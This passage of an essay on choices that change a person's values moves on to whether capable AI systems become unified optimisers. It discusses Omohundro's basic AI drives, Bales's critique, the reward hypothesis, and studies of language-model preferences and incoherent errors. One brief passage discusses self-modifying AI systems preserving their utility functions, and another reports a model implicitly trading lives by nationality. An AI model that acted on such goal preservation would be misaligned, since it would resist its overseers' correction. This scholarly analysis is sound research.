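Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, argues that having a first child usually does both. Paul compares a prospective parent to Mary, a scientist in a thought experiment by Frank Jackson. Mary has spent her life in a black-and-white room and knows every scientific fact about colour, but she learns something new when she first sees red. The argument is roughly this:

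1. To choose rationally on the basis of what an outcome would be like, a person must be able to give it at least an approximate value.
2. Before having a child, she can't know what having her own child would be like.
3. So she can't rationally give that experience even an approximate value.
4. So she can't rationally choose to have a child, or to remain childless, on that basis.

Rules for choosing under ignorance don't help, because they do without probabilities but still need values. Someone who picks the option with the least bad worst outcome, for example, has to know how bad each outcome would be. A prospective parent could instead follow the statistics and ignore her own feelings. The studies that Paul cites are mixed, but many find that parents with children at home are less satisfied with their lives on average. If a woman who has always wanted a child followed those findings, she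 would have to stay childless because of a survey, which Paul finds bizarre. A passage from Paul's 2014 book, which Rushton quotes in *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience*, limits the conclusion to decisions that people make by imagining what having a child would be like for them, so Paul isn't claiming that nobody can rationally decide to have one.

Most of the replies challenge the second step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Elizabeth Harman's suggestion that people can learn something about parenthood by caring for a much younger sibling or watching a close friend become a parent. Nathaniel Sharadin points out that parents are often short of sleep and money, and many graduate students know what that is like. Amy Kind argues that imagining parenthood differs from imagining babysitting only in how hard it is, so a person with a good imagination can work up from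 one to the other. Nomy Arpaly also blames poor imagination, giving the example that few people have considered that coffee would be cold by the time it reached a giraffe's stomach, although they could have known this.

Paul replies to Harman that someone who already knew what parenthood was like must have had the transformative experience earlier. This saves the claim, but only by making it true by definition. The more people learn from siblings, friends and novels, the fewer of them face the full problem. *Aspiration*, Thomason's review of Callard's book, describes Callard's similar point that prospective parents fantasise, read, and watch other people's children for years, so they make the decision in the middle of a longer change.

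Sarah Moss gives Paul some support. Suppose half of all people who give birth call it miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who may decline one can't assume that her own chance of finding birth miraculous is a half. Similarly, a prospective parent may not know which group of parents she resembles. This is a good reason to be uncertain, although people make many reasonable decisions with equally rough estimates.

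The murder pill suggests a different limit to Paul's argument. The peaceful person has no idea what it is like to enjoy killing, but she doesn't need to know, because she refuses the pill for the sake of her would-be victims. Paul allows that when enough is at stake apart from the experience, those other outcomes can settle the choice. The argument against changing one's values therefore holds if a person cares mainly about such outcomes, but not if she cares mainly about how her life will feel, because then she can't score the future by her present utility function either.

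Paul thinks that reflective choice may work well enough for deciding what music to listen to. The student could have listened to a quartet before enrolling. But if it bored her in September, she would learn little from that about how it would sound to her in June, after a year of training. Even if she knew how it would sound, she wouldn't know whether to judge the year by the values she had in September or the ones she would have in June.

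### Opting, converting and drifting

Ullmann-Margalit had described this second problem in the 1980s. In *Opting*, she argues that decision theory suits middle-sized choices, as Newtonian physics suits middle-sized objects, and runs into trouble with very big ones. She calls a big personal decision "opting" when it meets four conditions:

- It is likely to change the person's beliefs and values abruptly.
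- She can't go back, or only at a prohibitive cost.
- She knows both of these things, and believes that she has a real choice between viable alternatives.
- The option she rejects stays with her, as something she measures her life against.

A person opts when they make a major choice that will change their own desires. Edward VIII did this when he gave up the throne to marry, as did pioneers who left everything behind to found a new society. Such choices are hard to make rationally, even though so much is at stake, because choosing rationally means satisfying a consistent set of desires, and here the desires depend on the choice.

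A person who converts has no sense of choosing. She feels there is no other way, and she comes to see her earlier life as wrong. The same outward act can be either opting or converting. Heinrich Heine and Gustav Mahler converted from Judaism to Christianity to remove an obstacle to their careers, and Ullmann-Margalit thinks this may have been closer to opting. With his wager, Pascal also tried to replace conversion with a reasoned decision. He argued that non-believers should bet on God because of what they stand to gain, and he advised anyone who accepted the argument but still couldn't believe to start by going to mass. Like the student, such a person would begin by going through the motions for an outside reward.

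A person who drifts lacks a different part of the awareness that opting requires. She takes one step after another without realising that they will change her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes love this way. No single smile, coffee or dinner transforms anyone, but after some decades a person may find that the relationship has changed what she values.

The music student drifted into her new values. She could have dropped the course at any time, and she never chose between being a music lover and not being one, so she never needed a reason to adopt them. But recruits also drift into gangs, so it still matters whether there is good reason for such a change. In the tenth week she may notice that she has cancelled on her friends again and ask whether she wants this to continue, though she will answer with values that have already partly changed.

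### Did her values change at all?

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker proposed that economists should explain such cases without any change in tastes. Music was one of their own examples. In their model, people don't want concerts as such. They want the appreciation of music, which they produce from listening time and a stock of skill that grows with experience. In the simplest version,

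appreciation = hours of listening × skill

If the student's skill rises from 1 to 4.5, a two-hour concert gives her 9 units of appreciation instead of 2. The utility function, which counts each unit as 1, stays the same. Her Saturdays are now worth 9 by that function, instead of the 6 she got from her friends, so the course was worth taking even apart from the credit.

The model can explain a change if someone measures skill separately from enjoyment. It predicts that people will invest more in music when they are young, because they have longer to benefit. Researchers could also give two groups the same hours of listening, train only one of them to follow the themes, and see whether that group comes to enjoy the music more. But if the only evidence of greater skill is that she likes concerts more, "greater skill" is just another name for her new taste, and anyone can redescribe a new taste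 this way with a flexible enough utility function.

The murder pill is harder to describe in this way. It might count as a large gain in skill at enjoying violence, in which case someone who maximised only enjoyment would have reason to take it. Stigler and Becker could avoid this by including the victims' welfare in the utility function. They would then have to decide, for every change, which responses are products of skill and which are values. That seems fairly easy for the student, because she always wanted to enjoy her Saturdays, but it is much harder for someone who comes to think that music matters more than enjoyment.

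Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, let the judgements change. In their theory, people adopt worldviews that shape how they judge their experiences. A trait called mindset flexibility determines how much weight a person gives to the worldview she expects to have, relative to her current one, when she evaluates the future. If λ stands for that weight, a simple version of the idea is

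value = (1 − λ) · value by her present worldview + λ · value by her expected worldview

| Weight on the expected worldview (λ) | Saturdays with friends, no course | Saturdays at concerts, after the course |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 6 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 3/4 | 6 | 7.25 |
| 1 | 6 | 9 |

If we ignore the credit, a student who foresees the change takes the course when λ is above 4/7. When λ is 0, she scores the future as the realistic agent does, and when it is 1, as the hedonistic agent does. People probably fall between the two, which would explain why few would take the murder pill and why few would drop a music course for fear of enjoying it.

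In this theory, the trait and the way of combining worldviews stay fixed while the worldview changes. This could explain why one student embraces the course and another with the same tastes resists it, but researchers would first have to measure their flexibility in other decisions, because any single decision fits some value of λ. The student who enrolled for credit didn't foresee the change, so λ can't explain why she enrolled, but it might explain what happened next. Once committed to hours of listening, a flexible student could gain by adopting an outlook that made those hours seem worthwhile.

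Richard Pettigrew uses similar arithmetic to give advice. In OUPblog's example, someone deciding whether to adopt a child could use her current values, the values she would have afterwards, or a compromise. Cardiff University's *Choosing for changing selves I* adds the example of emigration, since research by the psychologist Anat Bardi suggests that migrants' values shift towards those of the society they join. Pettigrew's book *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) proposes a weighted sum of the utilities of one's past, present and future selves. The student might even give some weight to their ten-year-old self, who begged for piano lessons.

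Pettigrew's selves can have different utility functions, and only the rule for combining them stays the same. The proposal doesn't try to explain why the student came to love music, so nobody can fault it for merely redescribing the change. But the weights are hard to set because the selves, like the parts in Harsanyi's theorem, have no common unit of utility. And if the weight on future selves is large and fixed, a future self who values killing strongly enough could outweigh the peaceful person deciding whether to take the pill. She could prevent this by giving little weight to selves whose values she finds abhorrent, but then she is using her present values to decide which future values count. The student could do the same without discounting her future self, because nothing she cares about in September gives her reason to abhor a love of music.

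## Must intelligence be described as optimisation?

The music student wants different things from a free Saturday in June than she did in September, but nobody would call her less intelligent for it. She learned, planned and solved problems all year while her goals were changing. Yet some well-known definitions in AI research describe intelligence as a kind of maximising, and some AI researchers expect any sufficiently capable system to end up with a single utility function. If these researchers are right, the dieter's inner conflict is a sign of limited intelligence, and a more intelligent version of her would have less conflict.

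### Reward in every possible environment

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), compared psychologists' definitions of intelligence and condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In their mathematical version, the agent sends the environment an action, the environment returns an observation and a reward, and the cycle repeats. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and earns a reward for each correct guess. She should always guess one if the coins are fair, but if they are biased, an intelligent player will notice and change her guess.

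The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum covers every environment μ whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes μ, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts eight times as much as one that takes 13.

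Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because they think an intelligent agent should prefer the simplest explanation that fits its experience, a principle known as Occam's razor. For example, most people expect 10 after 2, 4, 6, 8, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would have a very low score because it can only play chess. A crude program that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation would score higher, since it can exploit simple patterns almost anywhere. AIXI has the highest possible score. It is a theoretical agent that weighs every environment compatible with its experience and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI or calculate an agent's exact score, because no program can compute K in general.

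The weights are open to dispute. Hibbard (2008) shows that the measure is biased unless one restricts the choice of reference machine, which is in effect the programming language used to measure program length. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

For a divided mind, it matters more that the goal comes from outside. The environment determines what earns a reward, and the agent's only goal is to collect as much as possible. Suppose an experimenter rewards the dieter for buying biscuits in March and for refusing them in April. To score well, she would have to switch on the first of April, and any lasting wish of her own, for biscuits or for health, would get in the way. A brilliant person who didn't care about the reward would look stupid. Legg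 and Hutter accept that an agent might be intelligent without pursuing any objective, but they reply that its intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequences. They also place no limits on how an agent works inside, so one made of conflicting parts could score well if it collected enough reward.

### Hitting a small target

Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) describe Legg and Hutter's idea as the "optimization power" concept of intelligence. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had proposed a way to quantify optimisation power in a 2008 essay, *Measuring Optimization Power*. It compares the number of possible outcomes with the number that are at least as good as the one that actually came about:

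optimisation power in bits = log₂(possible outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good)

A result in the top 1/1,024 of outcomes scores 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2 to the power of 10. If some outcomes are more likely than others, one adds up their probabilities instead of counting them.

Suppose the dieter passes the shop on ten afternoons and either buys biscuits or doesn't. There are 1,024 possible records, and their scores depend on which ranking we use:

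| Purchases in ten afternoons | Bits, if fewer are better | Bits, if more are better |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10 | 0 |
| One | 6.5 | 0.001 |
| Five | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Ten | 0 | 10 |

The same ten afternoons can be an impressive achievement or none, depending on how the possible outcomes are ranked. Yudkowsky's formula therefore needs a ranking before it can measure anything, just as Legg and Hutter's needs a reward.

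Yudkowsky suggests inferring the ranking from some of the evidence and testing it on the rest. Assuming that a mind is at work should improve our predictions by more than it complicates our description. If a coin always lands heads, adding that it wants to doesn't improve our predictions. This approach helps guard against inventing a utility function after the fact, but it doesn't help much with the dieter who buys biscuits on five afternoons out of ten. Her 0.7 bits could mean that nothing is steering her purchases, or that two strong motives are pulling in opposite directions.

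The formula also leaves out effort. Readers pointed out in the comments on the essay that someone who finds a lock's combination by insight gets the same number of bits as someone who tries every combination. One reader added that wealth and power also help people achieve unlikely goals. Yudkowsky reserves the word "intelligence" for optimisation that is efficient and works across many domains, so he does not equate it with bits.

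### Three meanings of "optimiser"

Both definitions concern results, so a high score doesn't show whether a system compares options before it acts, or whether it will want the same thing next week. An optimising process may have shaped the system without making it do either.

| | Did optimisation produce it? | Does it search among options? | Does it keep one goal? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dandelion seed | Yes, through natural selection | No | No |
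| Thermostat | Yes, through engineering | No | Yes, until someone turns the dial |
| Route planner | Yes, through engineering | Yes | No, each driver enters a new destination |
| Chess program | Yes, through engineering | Yes | Yes |
| The dieter | Yes, through natural selection and learning | Often | Not from one evening to the next afternoon |

Natural selection favoured genes that spread, but the people it produced don't all try to spread their genes, and many use contraception. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction about the language models behind AI chatbots. Training adjusts a model to reduce its errors, but the finished model is not automatically an optimiser, and developers have to train it to act as one.

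People clearly search for good options some of the time, and much of what we call intelligence is doing this well. But skilful searching doesn't by itself show that a person has a single utility function, because different searches may serve different goals. The dieter can find the quickest way to the gym on Monday and the cheapest biscuits on Tuesday.

### Would a capable system unify itself?

Expected utility theory is popular with academics, but Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* points out that this popularity gives an AI system no reason to follow the theory. The usual argument for following it is that a system with inconsistent preferences will lose out. Stephen Omohundro's talk *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009) argues that any agent must act as if it maximised expected utility and updated its probabilities correctly on new evidence, or others will be able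 to exploit it.

A person who keeps losing money this way may never find out why. A capable AI system might find the cause and, if it could edit its own program, remove it. Omohundro (2008) therefore predicts that self-improving systems will clarify their goals and come to represent them as utility functions. If the dieter had this power, she might delete either her craving or her diet, depending on when she used it. Either change would end the conflict, and the resulting agent would then have the reasons Everitt and colleagues describe for preserving its utility function.

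In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, which Harris summarises, the philosopher Adam Bales finds a fault in each step of this argument. A money pump harms a system only if somebody knows the system's preferences, has the right things to trade, and wants to take advantage. Someone that interested in exploiting a system can usually find an easier way, such as using better knowledge of the stock market, and satisfying the axioms doesn't protect the system against that.

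Consistency also takes effort. A flat with 30 features that may be present or absent can take over a billion forms, and a perfectly consistent buyer must rank them all without a contradiction. She could simplify the task by giving each feature a fixed number of points, but that works only if a balcony is worth the same to her on a quiet street as on a noisy one. In general, making every possible choice consistent takes more computation than any realistic agent has. An agent that settles for rough consistency in the situations it often meets can use the rest of its effort for something more useful.

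Even self-modification has a drawback for a system with cyclic preferences. Suppose a system prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and is designing a successor without this cycle. The successor must lack one of the three preferences. If it prefers A to C, it will sometimes pay to swap C for A, which its designer regards as paying to become worse off. The designer may still think the change is worthwhile despite this drawback.

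A system that avoids exploitation still need not be an expected utility maximiser. No known money pump forces a sure loss on agents who violate the continuity axiom. An agent that refuses to accept any risk of death for money might pay a penny to remove a one in a million risk, and another penny to remove a one in a billion risk. Each penny buys some safety, though the payments may look foolish. Petersen proves that agents with incomplete preferences can also avoid waste. Even if a system did maximise expected utility, we would need to know its utility function to predict what it would do, because any behaviour fits some utility function.

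Bales accepts that exploitation may push AI systems towards consistency in situations where they are likely to be exploited, such as their dealings with people. This conclusion is more plausible than the original one, but it allows a system to be consistent when it trades and inconsistent elsewhere.

### Capable without being unified

Humans are the most capable general problem-solvers that evolution has produced, yet Bales cites evidence that other animals often choose more consistently, and groups of nematode worms can pass a test of revealed preference. One explanation is that people notice more distinctions, so their preferences can clash in more ways. Similarly, many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences even when every director is consistent, yet these companies survive in competitive markets.

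Defenders of the argument can reply that people and companies lack the tools to change themselves completely. The dieter can't delete a craving from her brain, and a drug or a habit changes her desires slowly and only in part. *AI prediction case study 5* treats people who show no interest in improving themselves as evidence against Omohundro's thesis, or as a sign that its view of self-improvement is too narrow. A reader's comment on the case study suggests instead that such people may be maximising utility under constraints that hardly any AI system would face.

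This reply works better for people than for companies. A board can change its voting rules quickly, and it could hand all its decisions to one director if consistency mattered enough. Most boards don't, presumably because they value the different information and interests that directors bring. A mind made of parts might have similar reasons to keep its parts.

Better tools also don't determine how a system should use them. The academic in the first money pump could escape his cycle by reversing any one of three preferences, and a system that can edit itself faces the same choice. If its parts disagree about which preference to give up, each could use the power to edit to defeat the others, but they might also use it to protect a compromise. The counter-reply shows that human disunity is weak evidence about systems that can rewrite themselves, but not that human intelligence is incomplete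 until someone unifies it.

### Good enough

The economist Herbert Simon proposed in the 1950s that people usually look for an option that is good enough. In a passage that Hamidi and Deacon quote, Simon wrote that organisms "adapt well enough to 'satisfice'; they do not, in general, 'optimize.'" A satisficer sets a standard, called an aspiration level, and takes the first option that meets it. She raises the standard if good options turn up easily and lowers it if none appears. She doesn't have to rank the options she rejects or never looks at.

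Satisficing can also be the best policy for someone who takes the effort of searching into account. Suppose flats have scores spread evenly between 0 and 100, each viewing takes time and trouble equivalent to losing 2 points, and there are always more flats to see.

| Take the first flat that scores at least | Average number of viewings | Average score of the flat | Average score after viewing costs |
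| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 2 | 75 | 71 |
| 80 | 5 | 90 | 80 |
| 95 | 20 | 97.5 | 57.5 |

A standard of 80 gives the best result on average. When the best flat so far scores 80, one more viewing has a 20 percent chance of turning up a better one, with an average improvement of 10 points. The expected gain is therefore 2 points, the same as the amount deducted for each viewing. Someone who insists on 95 gets a better flat but loses more points on the extra viewings than the better flat adds.

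Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths generalise this idea in *Resource-rational analysis* (2020). They ask which way of thinking would serve a person best given the brain she has, the situations she meets, and the cost of her time and effort. Roughly, the best method of thinking is the one with the highest value of

expected utility of the resulting choice − expected cost of the thinking

Resource rationality keeps optimisation but applies it to how people use limited thought. A person can make predictable mistakes and still be resource-rational, because a more accurate method would take more thought than the added accuracy is worth.

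The approach can explain biases in detail. When people estimate a quantity, they often start from a number already in mind and adjust too little, which is how Lichtenstein and Slovic explained the high prices that people put on long shots. In 2018, Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues reported two experiments that separately varied the penalties for taking time and for making errors. People adjusted less when the time penalty was high and more when the error penalty was high, which would not happen if the bias were a fixed flaw in reasoning.

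Finding the best way to think would itself take a great deal of thought, but the person doesn't have to do this calculation. Evolution or experience could have given her a rule that works well, and the theorist can calculate afterwards how close it comes to the best one. A more serious worry is that a theorist could invent a mental cost to excuse any mistake. To prevent this, researchers have to measure the costs independently or vary them, as the experiments on adjustment did.

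Simon's satisficer and the resource-rational chooser may take the same flat, but the resource-rational calculation in the table requires a score for every flat and an exchange rate between scores and viewings. Simon's satisficer can have separate standards for rent, light and distance from work without having an opinion about how much light would make up for higher rent. Resource rationality therefore explains why a person with one utility function might fail to act on it perfectly, but it doesn't show that she has one. Limited thought also can't easily explain why the dieter is willing to pay the shopkeeper tonight to refuse her tomorrow, because she has already thought about tomorrow's choice.

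### Can every goal be a reward?

Many researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards, accept the reward hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, any goal can be represented as maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward over time. If it is true, a person's many aims could in principle be written as one quantity, even if the formula were complicated.

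Michael Bowling and colleagues worked out in 2023 exactly when this is possible. Four of their five conditions are von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, applied to whole histories of events. The fifth, which concerns time, requires roughly that putting the same step before two possible futures shrinks the difference in their value by a set factor.

Hamidi and Deacon argue that living things break some of these conditions. They accept that one reward can combine several needs with set points, as it did for Dulberg and colleagues' single learner. But they object that body temperature, water and salt have lethal limits, so a need may act as a requirement to satisfy rather than something to maximise. Their example is gathering food while keeping risk within a survival budget.

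Suppose an animal wants as much food as possible, provided that its risk of death stays at or below 1 percent a day.

| Plan for the day | Expected food | Risk of death | Within the limit? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forage | 10 | 2% | No |
| Toss a coin to decide whether to forage or hide | 5 | 1% | Yes |
| Hide | 0 | 0% | Yes |

The coin toss is the best plan that respects the limit. But no single reward can make the toss better than both foraging and hiding, just as no weighted sum could make the dieter prefer a coin toss to both a run and the sofa. The animal also violates the independence axiom. It prefers hiding to foraging, because foraging exceeds the limit, but it prefers an even chance of either to hiding for certain.

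The mathematics is sound, and it refutes the reward hypothesis as a claim about every definable goal. The best reply is that animals may not have goals of this kind. A fixed limit of 1 percent on its risk of death would serve an animal badly, because it should take more risk when it is starving and less when it is full. A single reward can represent this. An animal that dies loses all its later rewards. If these are worth 500 units of food, a 2 percent risk of death is an expected loss of 10 units, which equals what a day's foraging brings in. Food is worth more to the animal when it is hungrier, so it forages then and hides once it has eaten. It would alternate between the two without choosing at random, and an observer who didn't know how hungry it was might think it was keeping to a fixed risk limit.

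To distinguish the two accounts, researchers would have to hold hunger and danger constant and test whether the animal still mixed its choices so that its average risk stayed at a fixed level. Ordinary set points are not evidence that animals do this.

Hamidi and Deacon also argue that evolution produces forms of life that nobody can rank on one scale, because grass and grasshoppers, for example, succeed in different ways. This is a good reason to doubt that evolution as a whole maximises anything. But a grasshopper could have a complete ranking of its own options even if nobody can rank it against grass.

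### Do language models have consistent preferences?

If capability leads to consistency, more capable AI models should have preferences that fit a utility function better. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this with 23 language models and 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked a model which of two outcomes it would prefer and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options.

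Because the answers varied, the researchers gave each outcome x an average utility m(x) and a variance v(x), and fitted these numbers to the choices with the formula

chance of choosing x over y = Φ((m(x) − m(y)) ÷ √(v(x) + v(y)))

Here Φ converts its input into a probability using the normal, or bell-shaped, distribution. For example, if x is ahead by 1 on average and each variance is 0.5, the model's probability of choosing x is about 84 percent.

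The fit improved as models became larger. Among the largest, preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1 percent of randomly chosen triples of outcomes, compared with 25 percent for coin tosses. The value larger models gave a lottery was also closer to the average utility of its prizes. The researchers then asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time.

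These results are hard to reconcile with the view that language models merely repeat unrelated opinions from their training data. They are weaker evidence that the models are utility maximisers. Many of the 500 outcomes are very different, so even a rough ranking would avoid most cycles. Tversky found cycles in people by offering them bets that were almost alike. Forcing a choice between "A" and "B" also hides gaps in a model's preferences. The researchers treated greater decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but testing whether a slight improvement to one option changes the choice would be more informative. They also swapped the order of the options, so a model that always answers "A" will appear indifferent when it may have no preference at all.

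Critics have focused on how much the wording of the questions matters. The most widely reported finding was that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, implicitly traded about ten American lives for one Japanese life. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that this kind of result depended heavily on forcing the model to choose. When the model could also give a neutral answer, it mostly did. Another 2025 paper, *Alignment Revisited* by Zhuojun Gu, Quan Wang and Shuchu Han, compared the general principles that four models stated with their choices in specific situations, and found that a small change in the format of a question could often reverse the choice. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that a model may deny valuing some nationalities above others when asked outright, but they take the pattern across many choices to reveal its real values.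 People's preferences between bets also depend on how the experimenter asks, yet we don't assume that only one method reveals their real preferences.

One of the study's findings also complicates its conclusion. The researchers offered models a choice between $1,000 now and a different amount after 1 to 60 months. GPT-4o's choices fitted a hyperbolic discount curve closely and an exponential one poorly, and the hyperbola fitted better in larger models. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a sign that larger models give considerable weight to the distant future. But hyperbolic discounting also leads people to break their plans. If models kept judging delays this way as time passed, larger models would be less consistent over time, even though they are more consistent within a single session. This remains an inference, because the study did not follow any model through the delay.

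### Do more capable models make more systematic mistakes?

Hägele and colleagues looked at what models do when they fail. A model that pursues the wrong goal should fail in the same way each time, whereas a "hot mess" should fail differently each time. The researchers gave the same model the same task repeatedly, usually at least 30 times, and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

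Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one, and variance measures how much its results differ from that average. They call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". On programming tasks, they scored each attempt by which automatic tests the model's code passed. Three invented models show how the measure works there:

| | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
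| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always passes the same half of the tests and always fails the rest | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0% |
| Passes each test in half of its attempts | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Passes each test in 90% of its attempts | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

The measure describes a model's remaining errors, not how many there are, so a model can become more incoherent in this sense while becoming more reliable.

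The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of models on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. In every setting, errors were more random on tasks where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder tasks take longer, but difficulty doesn't seem to fully explain this pattern. Longer attempts at the same question were also much more incoherent than shorter ones, although about equally accurate. This doesn't prove that long reasoning causes erratic results, because a model may reason for longer when it has already become confused.

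Among the Qwen3 models tested, which had up to 32 billion adjustable parameters, larger models made fewer errors overall. As size increased, the remaining errors became more systematic on easy questions and more random on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

In the most direct test of optimisation, the researchers trained small models of different sizes to imitate a standard program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Each model then had to find the lowest point on its own. Larger models got closer to it, but their bias fell much faster than their variance, meaning that they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably. This is some evidence against the idea that a system trained to optimise will automatically become a dependable optimiser as it grows, but the task was simple and the models were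 trained only to imitate.

The researchers also report a survey in which one group of people ranked AI models, animals, famous humans and organisations by intelligence, and another ranked them by coherence. Those ranked more intelligent tended to be ranked less coherent. This may reflect how much people know about the complicated lives of clever humans, and it is weak evidence about how minds work.

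Random errors don't prove that a system lacks a goal. A student who wants to fail a test with four options per question could pick any of the three wrong answers at random and achieve her goal every time. By the Brier score, one of the measures Hägele and colleagues used, a third of her error would still count as variance. A person with a single aim and shaky hands would also look incoherent. The tasks in the study had clear right answers, and the researchers believe training had not rewarded the wrong thing. Where training does reward the wrong thing, they expect systematic error could come to dominate as models improve. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the trends may not hold for newer ones.

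The two sets of results are compatible. Mazeika and colleagues mostly asked for one choice at a time, while many of Hägele and colleagues' tasks required long chains of reasoning or action. A model could rank outcomes fairly consistently and still pursue them erratically, just as a person can score highly on a test of revealed preference and soon abandon her plans. Consistent answers to short questions are therefore poor evidence that a model or a person will pursue goals steadily over time.

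Erratic results are also easier to correct in some settings than others. When the researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers to the same science question, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, and bias stayed the same. Averaging works because the model can start each attempt afresh. An agent that acts in the world often can't, because each action changes the situation for the next one. Unless the agent notices and corrects its errors, they can build up even if its goal is clear.
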